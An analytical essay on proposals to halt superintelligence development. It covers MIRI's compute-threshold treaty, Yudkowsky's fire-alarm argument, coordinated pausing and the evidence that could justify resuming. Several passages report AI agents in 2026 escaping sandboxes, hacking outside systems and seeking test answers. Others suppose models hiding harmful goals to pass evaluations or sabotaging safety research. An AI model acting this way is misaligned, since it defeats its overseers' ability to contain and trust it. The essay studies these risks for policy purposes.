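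Ball had doubts about licensing too. He said that aviation regulators check claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of its turbines, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. He did not know what the equivalent would be for an AI that can do almost anything. He also feared that threatened industries and unions would use the regulator to block harmless systems that replaced workers. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

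### MIRI's draft agreement

Nate Soares of MIRI signed the statement, although he would have worded it differently. In November 2025, four of his colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a proposal for how governments could enforce such a prohibition. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would ban superintelligence outright and limit the computation that developers may use for training.

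| Computation used in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is the same as in Miotti's 2023 draft and a tenth of PauseAI's. According to Scher and colleagues, two openly available models exceeded 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of about four and gpt-oss-120B by a factor of about five. Unlike Miotti's draft, the agreement would let people keep using existing models. But it would immediately end frontier training, including the hypothetical 2026 run, which the statement might well allow.

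Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system. They prefer to stop too early, since a system that could cause a catastrophe would require controls on its use as well as on training. Better algorithms are another reason. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what would now take

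3^5 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP,

more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The coalition would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models. The authors call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

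Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each ran continuously at 10^15 operations per second, the 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibited level in about two years. Someone who stayed within the chip limit could therefore break the training rules, but only slowly.

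The rules for changing the limits are more exact than those in the other proposals. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body that updates the thresholds would answer to an Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Either country could veto an update. The whole council would have to agree to fundamental changes, and the members would hold a review conference every three years. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run, and the technical body could pause a run over alarming findings.

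Ball's warning about a cartel applies to part of this design, because two governments would control what everyone else may train. But the agreement would not allow them to build superintelligence during the halt. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the monitoring powers. They think having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might then end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

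The clause on ending the halt is less developed than the training rules. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until the conditions surrounding AI development were "no longer catastrophically dangerous". The authors suggest that world leaders might look for years of success by alignment researchers on related problems, agreement among experts that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open, and leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

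This list covers the statement's first condition in more detail but leaves out the second, and it includes no vote or survey of the public. Lifting the halt would presumably count as a fundamental change, which either the United States or China could block, however good the evidence. The two governments could also agree to lift the halt before any of the suggested conditions were met.

The halt could also fail before researchers had finished their work. Any member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, although the others could use that time to make sure the departing member did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might suspect another country of running a secret project. Those leaders would then have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

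## Does a demand to halt now assume that no warning will come?

MIRI's draft agreement, like the four demands, would take effect without waiting for an accident or an alarming test result. People who want this do not necessarily expect a catastrophe to come without warning. If the demand depended on that expectation, every AI failure that people noticed and survived would count against it, because it would show that warnings do come.

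A demand to halt now does not have to assume that no warning will come. Some supporters may hold that view because they expect the first serious failure to be too severe to recover from. Others may think a warning is possible but unreliable, because it could come too late, experts could disagree about what it means, or governments could ignore it. Still others may think the danger is already clear enough to justify a halt.

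Different evidence would count against each view. A single clear warning would refute the forecast that no warning will come. To change their mind, someone who thinks warnings are unreliable would need to see a record of warnings that led governments to act in time. Someone who thinks the danger is already plain could accept both kinds of evidence and still want a halt, but would have to reconsider if researchers found good reasons to think advanced AI was safe.

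### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

The best-known argument against waiting for a sign, Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is older than all four demands. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced it as a new blog post. The post begins with a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students completed a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

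Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember one that had turned out to be real. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

He was answering people who wanted to put off alignment research until AGI was closer. He thought they were waiting for an alarm that would never sound, and he gave five reasons to start at once. The first, which he took from Stuart Russell, was that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing today, and anyone who preferred to wait would at least have a timetable.

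Second, even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Third, when a breakthrough happens depends on what the leading team knows, and most people know less than that team. Fourth, researchers judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

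His last reason was that confident forecasts were often not based on any model. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers whose median forecast put full automation of work either 121 or 44 years away, depending on how the question described it.

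There may still be signs. Yudkowsky compares them to smoke under a door, which people can always explain away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered the program AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go more worrying because its methods were more general, but he accepted that others could dismiss it in the same way.

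He also doubted that a clearer sign would help much. He argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit numbers will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a competent country would not have relied on them. By this "law of continued failure", governments that ignore a distant danger will probably also mishandle a warning that it is close.

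The essay therefore supports the view that nobody can rely on a warning. When Yudkowsky writes that there will be no fire alarm, "Period", he means that there will be no sign that everyone accepts, and governments can act on much less than that. He comes closest to predicting no warning when he gives a significant probability to a scenario in which people outside a secret project see little sign of the technology until it is used, as with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. He treats this as one possibility among several.

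The argument also needs adapting before it can support a halt. Yudkowsky wrote about the arrival of AGI rather than accidents, and about when to begin research rather than when to stop development. Starting research too early wastes some salaries, whereas stopping development too early could delay useful technology by years. His law of continued failure is too strong as a generalization, since aviation regulators have often tightened their rules after crashes. It is more convincing as a reason not to count on such a response.

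### What the four texts say about warnings

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter contains no forecast about whether a warning will come. The institute argued for acting now because it saw the danger as already plain from the race between labs and the abilities of their existing systems.

The 2025 statement gives no reason for its prohibition and does not mention warnings, so people with any of the three views could sign it. A signatory could even expect several warnings before the ban stopped any work, because that might not happen for some time.

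The summary of *A Narrow Path* does not address this question either. But Miotti has said that even five or ten years would be a tight deadline for governments, which suggests that a warning would have to come years ahead to be useful.

PauseAI addresses the question most directly in its FAQ, where it says that superintelligence might take months or decades and that "we should act as if we have very little time left", so as not to be caught off guard. PauseAI is proposing a rule for planning under uncertainty and does not claim to know that time is short. As evidence, it says that people had expected AI to pass the SAT, an American university entrance test, in 2055, but an AI system did so in 2023. This shows that forecasts of AI's abilities can be badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence on whether a visible accident would come before a catastrophe.

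In its article on how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI supports the same approach with a rule it attributes to Russell. When a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if the shortest possible deadline were the real one. Under this rule, a student whose exam will be either next week or in three months should start revising today. The student loses little by starting early, and the revision will still be useful if the exam is later.

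The rule works less well when acting early has large downsides. It also doesn't depend on how likely the shortest deadline is. If there were a tiny chance of superintelligence next month, people following the rule literally would favour measures that could help within a month, and nobody would begin a treaty that took years to negotiate.

PauseAI does not apply Russell's rule that literally. In the same article, it accepts that pausing too early could mean losing some of the benefits of AI, and that governments must weigh that loss against the risks. It then argues that the chance of catastrophe soon is "already large enough" to justify a pause. Its case depends more on that judgement than on Russell's rule, and the judgement would still hold if a warning were likely.

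PauseAI adds two practical reasons for not waiting. Getting from protests to a working treaty could take many years, and meanwhile companies will invest more in AI and have more reason to lobby against a pause. If a treaty takes five years and a warning comes two years before the catastrophe, a campaign that begins with the warning will produce the treaty three years too late. This is a good reason to start campaigning and drafting early, but a weaker reason to start the halt itself early, because governments could in principle prepare a treaty and bring it into force later.

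| Text | Reason for starting now | Position on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | The race between labs and the abilities of current systems | Silent |
| PauseAI's FAQ and its article on risks | Risk already large enough, and time may be short | Do not count on one |
| Summary of *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | AI could cause extinction | Silent |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | None in the sentence itself | Silent |

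None of the four texts relies on the forecast that no warning will come, and other calls for a ban don't need it either. Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that governments should urgently prohibit superintelligence because companies are openly trying to build it and AI's abilities are growing much faster than researchers' understanding of how to control it. The essay bases its case on dangers it presents as already visible.

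### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, without a halt, AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that if a catastrophe is on the way, there is an 80 per cent chance of a warning that comes in time and that governments heed. Waiting then fails in the other 20 per cent of cases, which leaves a risk of

10% × (1 − 0.80) = 2%.

If an immediate halt would remove the risk completely, it is better than waiting as long as it does less than 2 per cent of the harm the catastrophe would do. For a catastrophe that killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, 2 per cent means an expected 160 million deaths. A halt would therefore be better than waiting if the delay to new medicines caused 50 million deaths, but worse if it caused 200 million.

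| Chance of a timely, heeded warning | Risk left by waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The case for halting now is strongest if there is no chance of a warning, but it doesn't depend on that assumption. Halting early would have some benefit unless a warning were certain to come and governments were certain to heed it in time.

Eighty per cent is also more optimistic than it may sound, because several things have to go right. A 95 per cent chance that a warning comes, a 95 per cent chance that it comes in time and a 90 per cent chance that governments then act give a combined chance of about 81 per cent. If governments act only half the time, the combined chance falls to 45 per cent and the risk of waiting rises to about 5.5 per cent. Someone can therefore be almost sure that a warning will come and still have a good reason not to wait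 for it.

The example assumes that a halt would work perfectly, which no real halt would. If a halt prevented only half of all catastrophes, whether it began now or after a warning, the advantage of starting now would shrink from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The example also ignores the cost of halting later. If a later halt cost as much as an immediate one, governments that waited would still bear that cost in 8 per cent of cases, and the break-even cost would rise slightly, to about 2.2 per cent of the loss. False alarms would raise it further.

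Other omissions are harder to put into numbers. Developers might learn enough during the wait to reduce the original 10 per cent, as Nora Belrose would expect. But cheaper chips and stronger lobbies might make a later halt harder to enforce, and the warning might do serious harm. The most dangerous systems might also be the least likely to give a warning, if they could hide what they were doing, so a warning rate based on minor accidents could be too high.

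The original risk matters most. Dean Ball estimates a 0.01 per cent chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people. The same chance of a warning would reduce that risk to 0.002 per cent, or an expected 160,000 deaths if a takeover killed everyone. A long halt could easily cause more deaths than that, so Ball and PauseAI could disagree about the halt even if they agreed completely about warnings.

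### Halts that wait for a danger sign

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have practised it since childhood. Developers or governments could similarly choose a sign of danger in advance and agree how to respond. Two proposals are attempts to build such an alarm.

The earlier one dates from September 2023, six months after the pause letter. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe a scheme for frontier developers with five steps:

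1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
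4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds have been reached.

A model "fails" by showing a dangerous ability. Alaga and Schuett name this trigger as one of the main differences between their scheme and a general moratorium. They want a very high danger threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also consider it crucial that no dangerous model passes. They leave open how to balance these aims and how alike two models must be to count as similar.

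In this scheme, a warning is a test result, so it can come before anyone is harmed, and the public may not need to hear about it. But someone must have designed a test for the right ability, and the developer must run it honestly. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of no tests for several of the abilities that worried them. They also feared that developers might, deliberately or not, run the tests in ways that kept their models below the threshold.

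Alaga and Schuett discuss four ways to get developers to pause after a failed test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all submit to the same auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor especially promising because it would be more reliable than a voluntary promise and easier to achieve than a law. The voluntary version needs a more public warning than the others, since people must hear about a failed test before they can pressure developers.

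In an expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent of 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The word "sufficiently" probably raised agreement, because respondents could accept the statement while disagreeing about where the threshold lies.

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave the decision to pause development to public bodies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that a network of government AI safety institutes set a computation threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during its development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that its development paused. The United States and China would both need to join, and the treaty would cover military as well as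 civilian models.

Here a warning is an official finding, which could rest on tests or on a developer's failure to make a good case that its risks fall below a stated level. The proposal is unclear about who bears the burden of proof in doubtful cases. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the pause begins when they "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what should happen if the institutes can reach neither conclusion.

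Such cases could be common. According to Scholefield and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI systems valid, reliable and comprehensive, and the British institute that tests these systems says it cannot certify them as safe. They also cite a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

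Governments would have to sign the treaty before any of this could happen. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want to require companies to report AI incidents. Their proposal may therefore need two warnings: visible harm to persuade governments to join, and later an official finding to start a pause.

If either scheme worked well, a warning would be more likely to come in time and be heeded, which would weaken the case for halting now. But both schemes depend on tests that their proposers consider immature. Alaga and Schuett also concede that by the time a model failed a test, it might already be so dangerous that pausing its training would not be enough.

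### Does PauseAI need warnings to succeed?

Governments rarely restrict a profitable industry before something has gone wrong. Some critics therefore argue that PauseAI's political strategy depends on warning shots, even if its reasoning does not. They expect that a power-seeking AI system would avoid spectacular attacks. It would be more likely to sabotage safety research or run unmonitored copies of itself on its developer's computers, and the public might never find out. PauseAI's strategy would then require both that alignment is hard and that the warnings are still obvious enough to change policy, which the critics think is unlikely.

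One reply is that "there will be no warning" was always meant as a standard for plans, which should work even if no warning comes. A halt already in force would meet that standard, so the reply supports the demand to halt now. It does not support a campaign strategy that needs an accident to win support, because that strategy would fail if no warning came.

A better reply is that small warnings can matter too. News that a company caught a model trying to escape is almost as alarming as news of an actual escape. Campaigns can also win support without any incident. PauseAI relies on protests, lobbying and public information, and ControlAI had persuaded more than 20 British parliamentarians before the summer of 2026. Da Rui and Fournes say a pause needs, among other things, a visible public mandate and a technical framework, and campaigners can work on both in advance. Without that preparation,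 even a clear warning might lead only to a hurried and ineffective law.

Tegmark said he wanted the 2023 letter to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, an aim that also fits Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room. A long list of respected signatories can partly serve as an alarm by showing worried people that others are worried too.

The critics are still right that warnings would help PauseAI politically. But the more likely an effective warning is, the weaker the campaign's argument against waiting for one. PauseAI would do best if there were many small warnings, enough to win votes but too unreliable to wait for. The objection concerns PauseAI's chances of getting a halt, though, and governments could have good reason to halt AI even if they were unlikely to do it.

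### How the campaigns read the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside companies' computer systems, as The Korea Times (*AI industry debate*, 2026) and many other outlets reported. The phrase "warning shot" soon appeared in headlines such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement, also used the term "warning shot". Its monthly newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) describes one of the break-ins as the latest in "an increasingly concerning series". It mentions the 2023 letter and quotes a call for a "verifiable pause", but does not revise either demand. The institute also welcomed, as another step in the right direction, a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help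 develop ways to "pace" automated AI development.

In his September opinion piece, ControlAI's Miotti cited the rogue agents but argued that pacing the development of superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He still wanted a worldwide prohibition, but his account of how to enforce it seems to have changed since *A Narrow Path*, which proposed an international commission. Miotti now wrote that a ban "does not mean a global regulator". He wanted a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements, and use deterrence and their control over chips to stop anyone else from building it.

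Miotti also reported much more political support. Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, and more than 70 parliamentarians soon called on the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill. Miotti linked the increase to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who said that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's statement was neither an AI incident nor a research finding, so it was not a warning shot as defined here. If Miotti is right about its effect, a worried insider may sometimes influence politicians more than an accident does.

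PauseAI's tone changed the most. Its FAQ, whose most recent examples are from 2023, says that most of the next models will probably not be an existential threat and advises people to act "as if" there were little time left. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026) tells employees of AI companies that there is no time left. In it, the head of the campaign writes that the worst threats PauseAI had predicted "are here" and that the next generation of AI will probably bring a large-scale catastrophe or a loss of control.

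PauseAI still demands a coordinated pause of frontier development. It now also asks employees to resign and blow the whistle, and it wants all empirical alignment research to stop because it believes such research speeds up AI and gives companies an excuse to continue. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier proposal to approve some training runs so that researchers could learn from them.

The essay also describes a warning that did not stop the work. By PauseAI's account, OpenAI discovered in early July that agents it was training on isolated machines had hacked its infrastructure and gained internet access. It fixed the software flaws they had used and resumed training two days later, and the agents then broke out again. If this is accurate, the people closest to the system noticed the problem and treated it as a fault to repair, which supports the view that a warning can come in time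 without anyone heeding it.

In the autumn, PauseAI's branches continued to ask for a halt. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November and called on Germany to begin negotiating an international AI agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain. Hundreds marched in London that month, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. One protester there wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems and said that this was separate from his worries about cyber security, so the break-ins were not his main reason for a halt.

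None of the three organisations had to abandon a forecast, because none of the four demands had relied on one. But it may look suspicious that campaigns which already wanted a halt treated the incidents as further support. If both incidents and their absence support a halt, no event could count against it. To avoid this problem, campaigns that take an incident as evidence that catastrophe is more likely must also accept that a long period without incidents makes it somewhat less likely, though perhaps not by enough to change the decision.

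People who had planned to wait for a warning now had to decide whether this was the warning. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says it was, and that it has not had the attention it deserves. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell says that loss-of-control events are already happening, so far only in cyberspace, and could easily spread to financial markets. The Korea Times, however, reported in September that experts were still divided on how likely a catastrophe was. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Yudkowsky had expected an argument much like this one.

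An agreed trigger might have settled the matter faster, but no treaty gave a safety institute the power to order a pause. Even under coordinated pausing, the answer would have depended on what counted as a failed test. The OpenAI agents went outside the cyber security evaluation they were taking to look for the answers. Their score might have measured the hacking skills the evaluators meant to test, but the break-in itself was more alarming evidence. Alaga and Schuett had raised a related problem in 2023, when they warned that trying to provoke dangerous behaviour in a test could itself be dangerous.

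## What evidence would allow development to resume?

With a trigger agreed in advance, governments in 2026 would have known when to start a halt, but they would have needed a different test to decide when to end it. A flawed test can let dangerous work resume or keep safe work stopped permanently. The four demands rely on six kinds of test: elapsed time, safety beyond reasonable doubt, proof, scientific consensus, public consent and approval by an institution.

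### Six kinds of test

Elapsed time is the easiest test to apply. Anyone can check whether the period has ended, and nobody can then block development from resuming unless the period is only a minimum, as in the 2023 letter. It is also the easiest test to pass without learning anything, since a lab that spends six months planning its next training run may restart on the same day as one that spends the time on safety.

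The Future of Life Institute (FLI) standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", comes from criminal law, where a jury hears both sides and decides a question about the past. A safety finding concerns what a system will do in future, including in situations that nobody has tried. FLI wanted outside experts to audit the safety protocols, so they would be the natural people to apply the standard, but they would need time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Auditors who find nothing in a week may have no doubts only because they lacked the time to find problems. On the other hand, a few respected sceptics could hold up the work for years, since FLI never said how many experts must doubt a system's safety for the doubt to count as reasonable.

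Proof leaves less to opinion because other mathematicians, and often computers, can check it. But a proof covers only the property it states, and it depends on assumptions about everything else. Suppose a developer proves that an AI system cannot reach the internet from its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, provided that the sandbox's software works as documented. In OpenAI's own tests in 2026, AI agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. With such a flaw, the developer's proof could be correct and the system could still escape. "Safe" is also much harder to define than "cannot reach the internet", so a standard of proof could block work forever if nobody finds the right definition.

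Scientific consensus depends on whom one counts. Suppose 70 per cent of 2,000 AI researchers say they are satisfied, but only 80 of the 200 who specialise in safety do. A company could truthfully report that 70 per cent of the field was satisfied, while a campaigner could truthfully report that 60 per cent of the safety specialists were not. Researchers can also agree too early, if they all rely on the same flawed tests, or never agree at all.

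A vote or a poll can measure public consent, but voters can approve something dangerous or refuse something safe. In the poll FLI released in 2025, 30 per cent of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If those people never changed their minds, a simple majority in favour of developing it would require about 71 per cent of everyone else, and a two-thirds majority would require about 95 per cent, which is hard to imagine for any disputed policy.

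If an institution must approve the resumption of development, it still has to decide what evidence it wants. A weak regulator may approve whatever companies submit, and an overworked or very cautious one may approve nothing. Governments also have to decide who carries out the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's framework that assumes a new industry of private assessors. It points out that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

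The AI Security Institute, a British public body, has three years' experience of testing frontier models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing it. An agency like the one PauseAI wants would need powers that the institute does not seek, as well as better methods.

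### One case under four demands

Suppose a halt began two years ago. Since then, every model that evaluators examined has passed its safety tests. Several independent teams have replicated a method for identifying a model's goals from its internal workings. In surveys, 70 per cent of researchers are satisfied that work could resume safely, and 45 per cent of the public want it to resume. A developer now asks to train a model it expects to be superintelligent.

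| Demand | May the work resume? | Deciding fact | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Yes, under the request itself | Two years is longer than six months | Whether 30% of researchers make a reasonable doubt |
| PauseAI's treaty | Probably not | No guarantee of safety, and no sign of democratic control | How broad a consensus has to be |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | No | The summary has no clause for lifting the ban | When work on transformative AI may begin |
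| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | No | 45% is not strong public buy-in | Whether 70% is a broad scientific consensus |

The letter's request would have stopped applying to the developer eighteen months earlier, regardless of the evaluation results. The letter's separate principle about confidence might still count against the project, but FLI didn't say who should apply it.

PauseAI's agency would have to ask for a guarantee. The inspection method provides strong experimental evidence but not proof, so much depends on whether 70 per cent is enough for the "broad consensus" that PauseAI mentions elsewhere. The 45 per cent figure is weak evidence that PauseAI's other condition, democratic control, has been met, because people can have firm control over AI companies and still oppose superintelligence, or want superintelligence without having any control over who builds it. The agency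 should refuse the run until it knows more about this control, though it could still approve a smaller one.

Under *A Narrow Path*, the inspection method might count as the kind of scientific progress that ControlAI hopes for in Phase 2. If the international institutions were already stable, developers might begin work on controllable transformative AI, but not on superintelligence. Neither survey would affect the outcome. Under Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, the agency could find the same evidence compelling and lift its limit on computation, or it could keep the limit.

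Only the 2025 statement makes public opinion decisive. Supporters could be the largest group at 45 per cent, with 25 per cent opposed and 30 per cent undecided, but few people would call that strong support. The researchers' answer may also fall short, because they think only that work *could* resume safely, not that it *will*.

If the halt were only five months old, the letter would forbid the run, and the other three answers would stay the same. If public support rose to 75 per cent instead, the answer under the statement would change from "no" to "unclear", because people could still argue about the researchers. Alternatively, if other teams found that the inspection method didn't work, the developer would lose its best evidence of safety but could still go ahead under the letter.

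### A clean record and a reason to expect safety

People who want an immediate halt say that a lack of warnings does not show that AI is safe. By the same reasoning, two years of clean evaluations might not show it either, and critics could fairly ask whether any evidence would. That depends on how likely a dangerous system would be to produce the same evidence.

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 tests and see no failures. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

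3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%.

A popular model might perform ten million tasks a day, so this result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are wrong train times, but not if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

The tests may also not resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures and restored limited access. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic similarly argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a chatbot behaves as a conversation develops.

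A model that hides a harmful goal would be harder still to catch. Suppose regulators think it equally likely that a model is safe or that it hides such a goal. A safe model would pass the evaluations 99 per cent of the time, and a model with a hidden goal 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

More tests of the same kind would add little, because a model that had fooled the evaluators once could probably do it again. Now suppose the goal-inspection method clears 95 per cent of safe models but only 5 per cent of those with hidden goals. If it clears this model too, the probability of safety rises to

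(0.99 × 0.95) ÷ (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. Researchers could estimate it by deliberately training models with harmful goals and counting how many the method missed. But those models might differ from one that developed a harmful goal by accident, and a much more capable model might hide its goal better. Replication guards against honest mistakes, but it does not solve this problem if every team tests the method on similar models.

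An explanation of why a system does not behave dangerously would go further than a good detector, because it would also predict what would change that behavior. Bridge engineers, for example, can calculate what load would make a bridge collapse. An AI developer with a comparable explanation might predict that a certain change in the training data would produce a harmful goal, then make that change in a small model and find the predicted goal. A false explanation would probably fail some of these tests, so several successes would be stronger evidence than another year without an accident. Supporters of a halt can therefore dismiss a clean record and still accept this other kind of evidence, as long as they say what an explanation would have to predict.

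Engineers in other industries combine test results and explanations in a **safety case**. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. This standard is lower than PauseAI's guarantee and allows some risk to remain.

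*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers build such an argument. They draw a boundary around the system, specify the conditions in which it will operate, assess what could go wrong and collect evidence that their precautions work. This continues from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Long, a doctoral student who works with safety researchers in York, argues that anyone who tries this with advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems about how agents work. Even drawing the boundary is difficult, because engineers can't assume that an AI agent will stay inside it, as they can with a turbine. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents left theirs and broke into other companies' systems.

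### Could a pause become permanent?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an AI pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would adopt legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might pass such a ban deliberately or extend a temporary one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Strict regulation could also stop a legal technology from growing, as Barnett thought had happened to nuclear power in the United States.

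Barnett considered the standard of proof a likely cause. Many researchers worry about systems that could hide their intentions even from people who examine them closely, and he knew of no way to strictly prove that a new system was not one of them. Without a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally, he did not expect developers to meet such a standard in six months, and doubted they could in decades or perhaps even centuries. Waiting would also make governments more reluctant to lift the pause, because they would fear the sudden jump in AI's abilities that worried Belrose.

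PauseAI has responded to the general worry about an endless pause by proposing to state in advance when development should resume. Stated conditions would help if a government wanted to keep the ban for another reason, such as protecting jobs, because it would have to admit that the original reason no longer applied. But they do not answer Barnett's argument about proof, which is that developers could never meet the condition. Writing the condition down would not make it easier to meet. The German moratorium was not kept short by having a stated length either.

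PauseAI accepts the possibility of a permanent ban if alignment is unsolvable. Barnett thought the drawbacks of such a ban were too great, partly because training would eventually become so cheap that only something like a global police state could enforce it. He also thought that the case for an AI catastrophe lacked firm evidence from real systems, and noted how well GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this second point because they are evidence from real systems, but they don't bring anyone closer to a strict proof of safety.

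Barnett made an exception for a breakthrough in understanding models, and the hypothetical case includes one. A regulator who required strict proof would still have to reject the inspection method, but strong evidence might be enough for a less strict one. PauseAI could therefore reduce the risk of a permanent pause by replacing "provably safe" with a standard that can be met with experimental evidence, but it would then have to accept some risk of being wrong.

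### Resuming in small steps

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2023 that development could resume in stages. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he wrote, the world would pause work on stronger general AI, on hardware for large training runs and on major improvements in algorithms. Work would resume once it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would pause again before the risk became larger. He thought this sequence might last for decades. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

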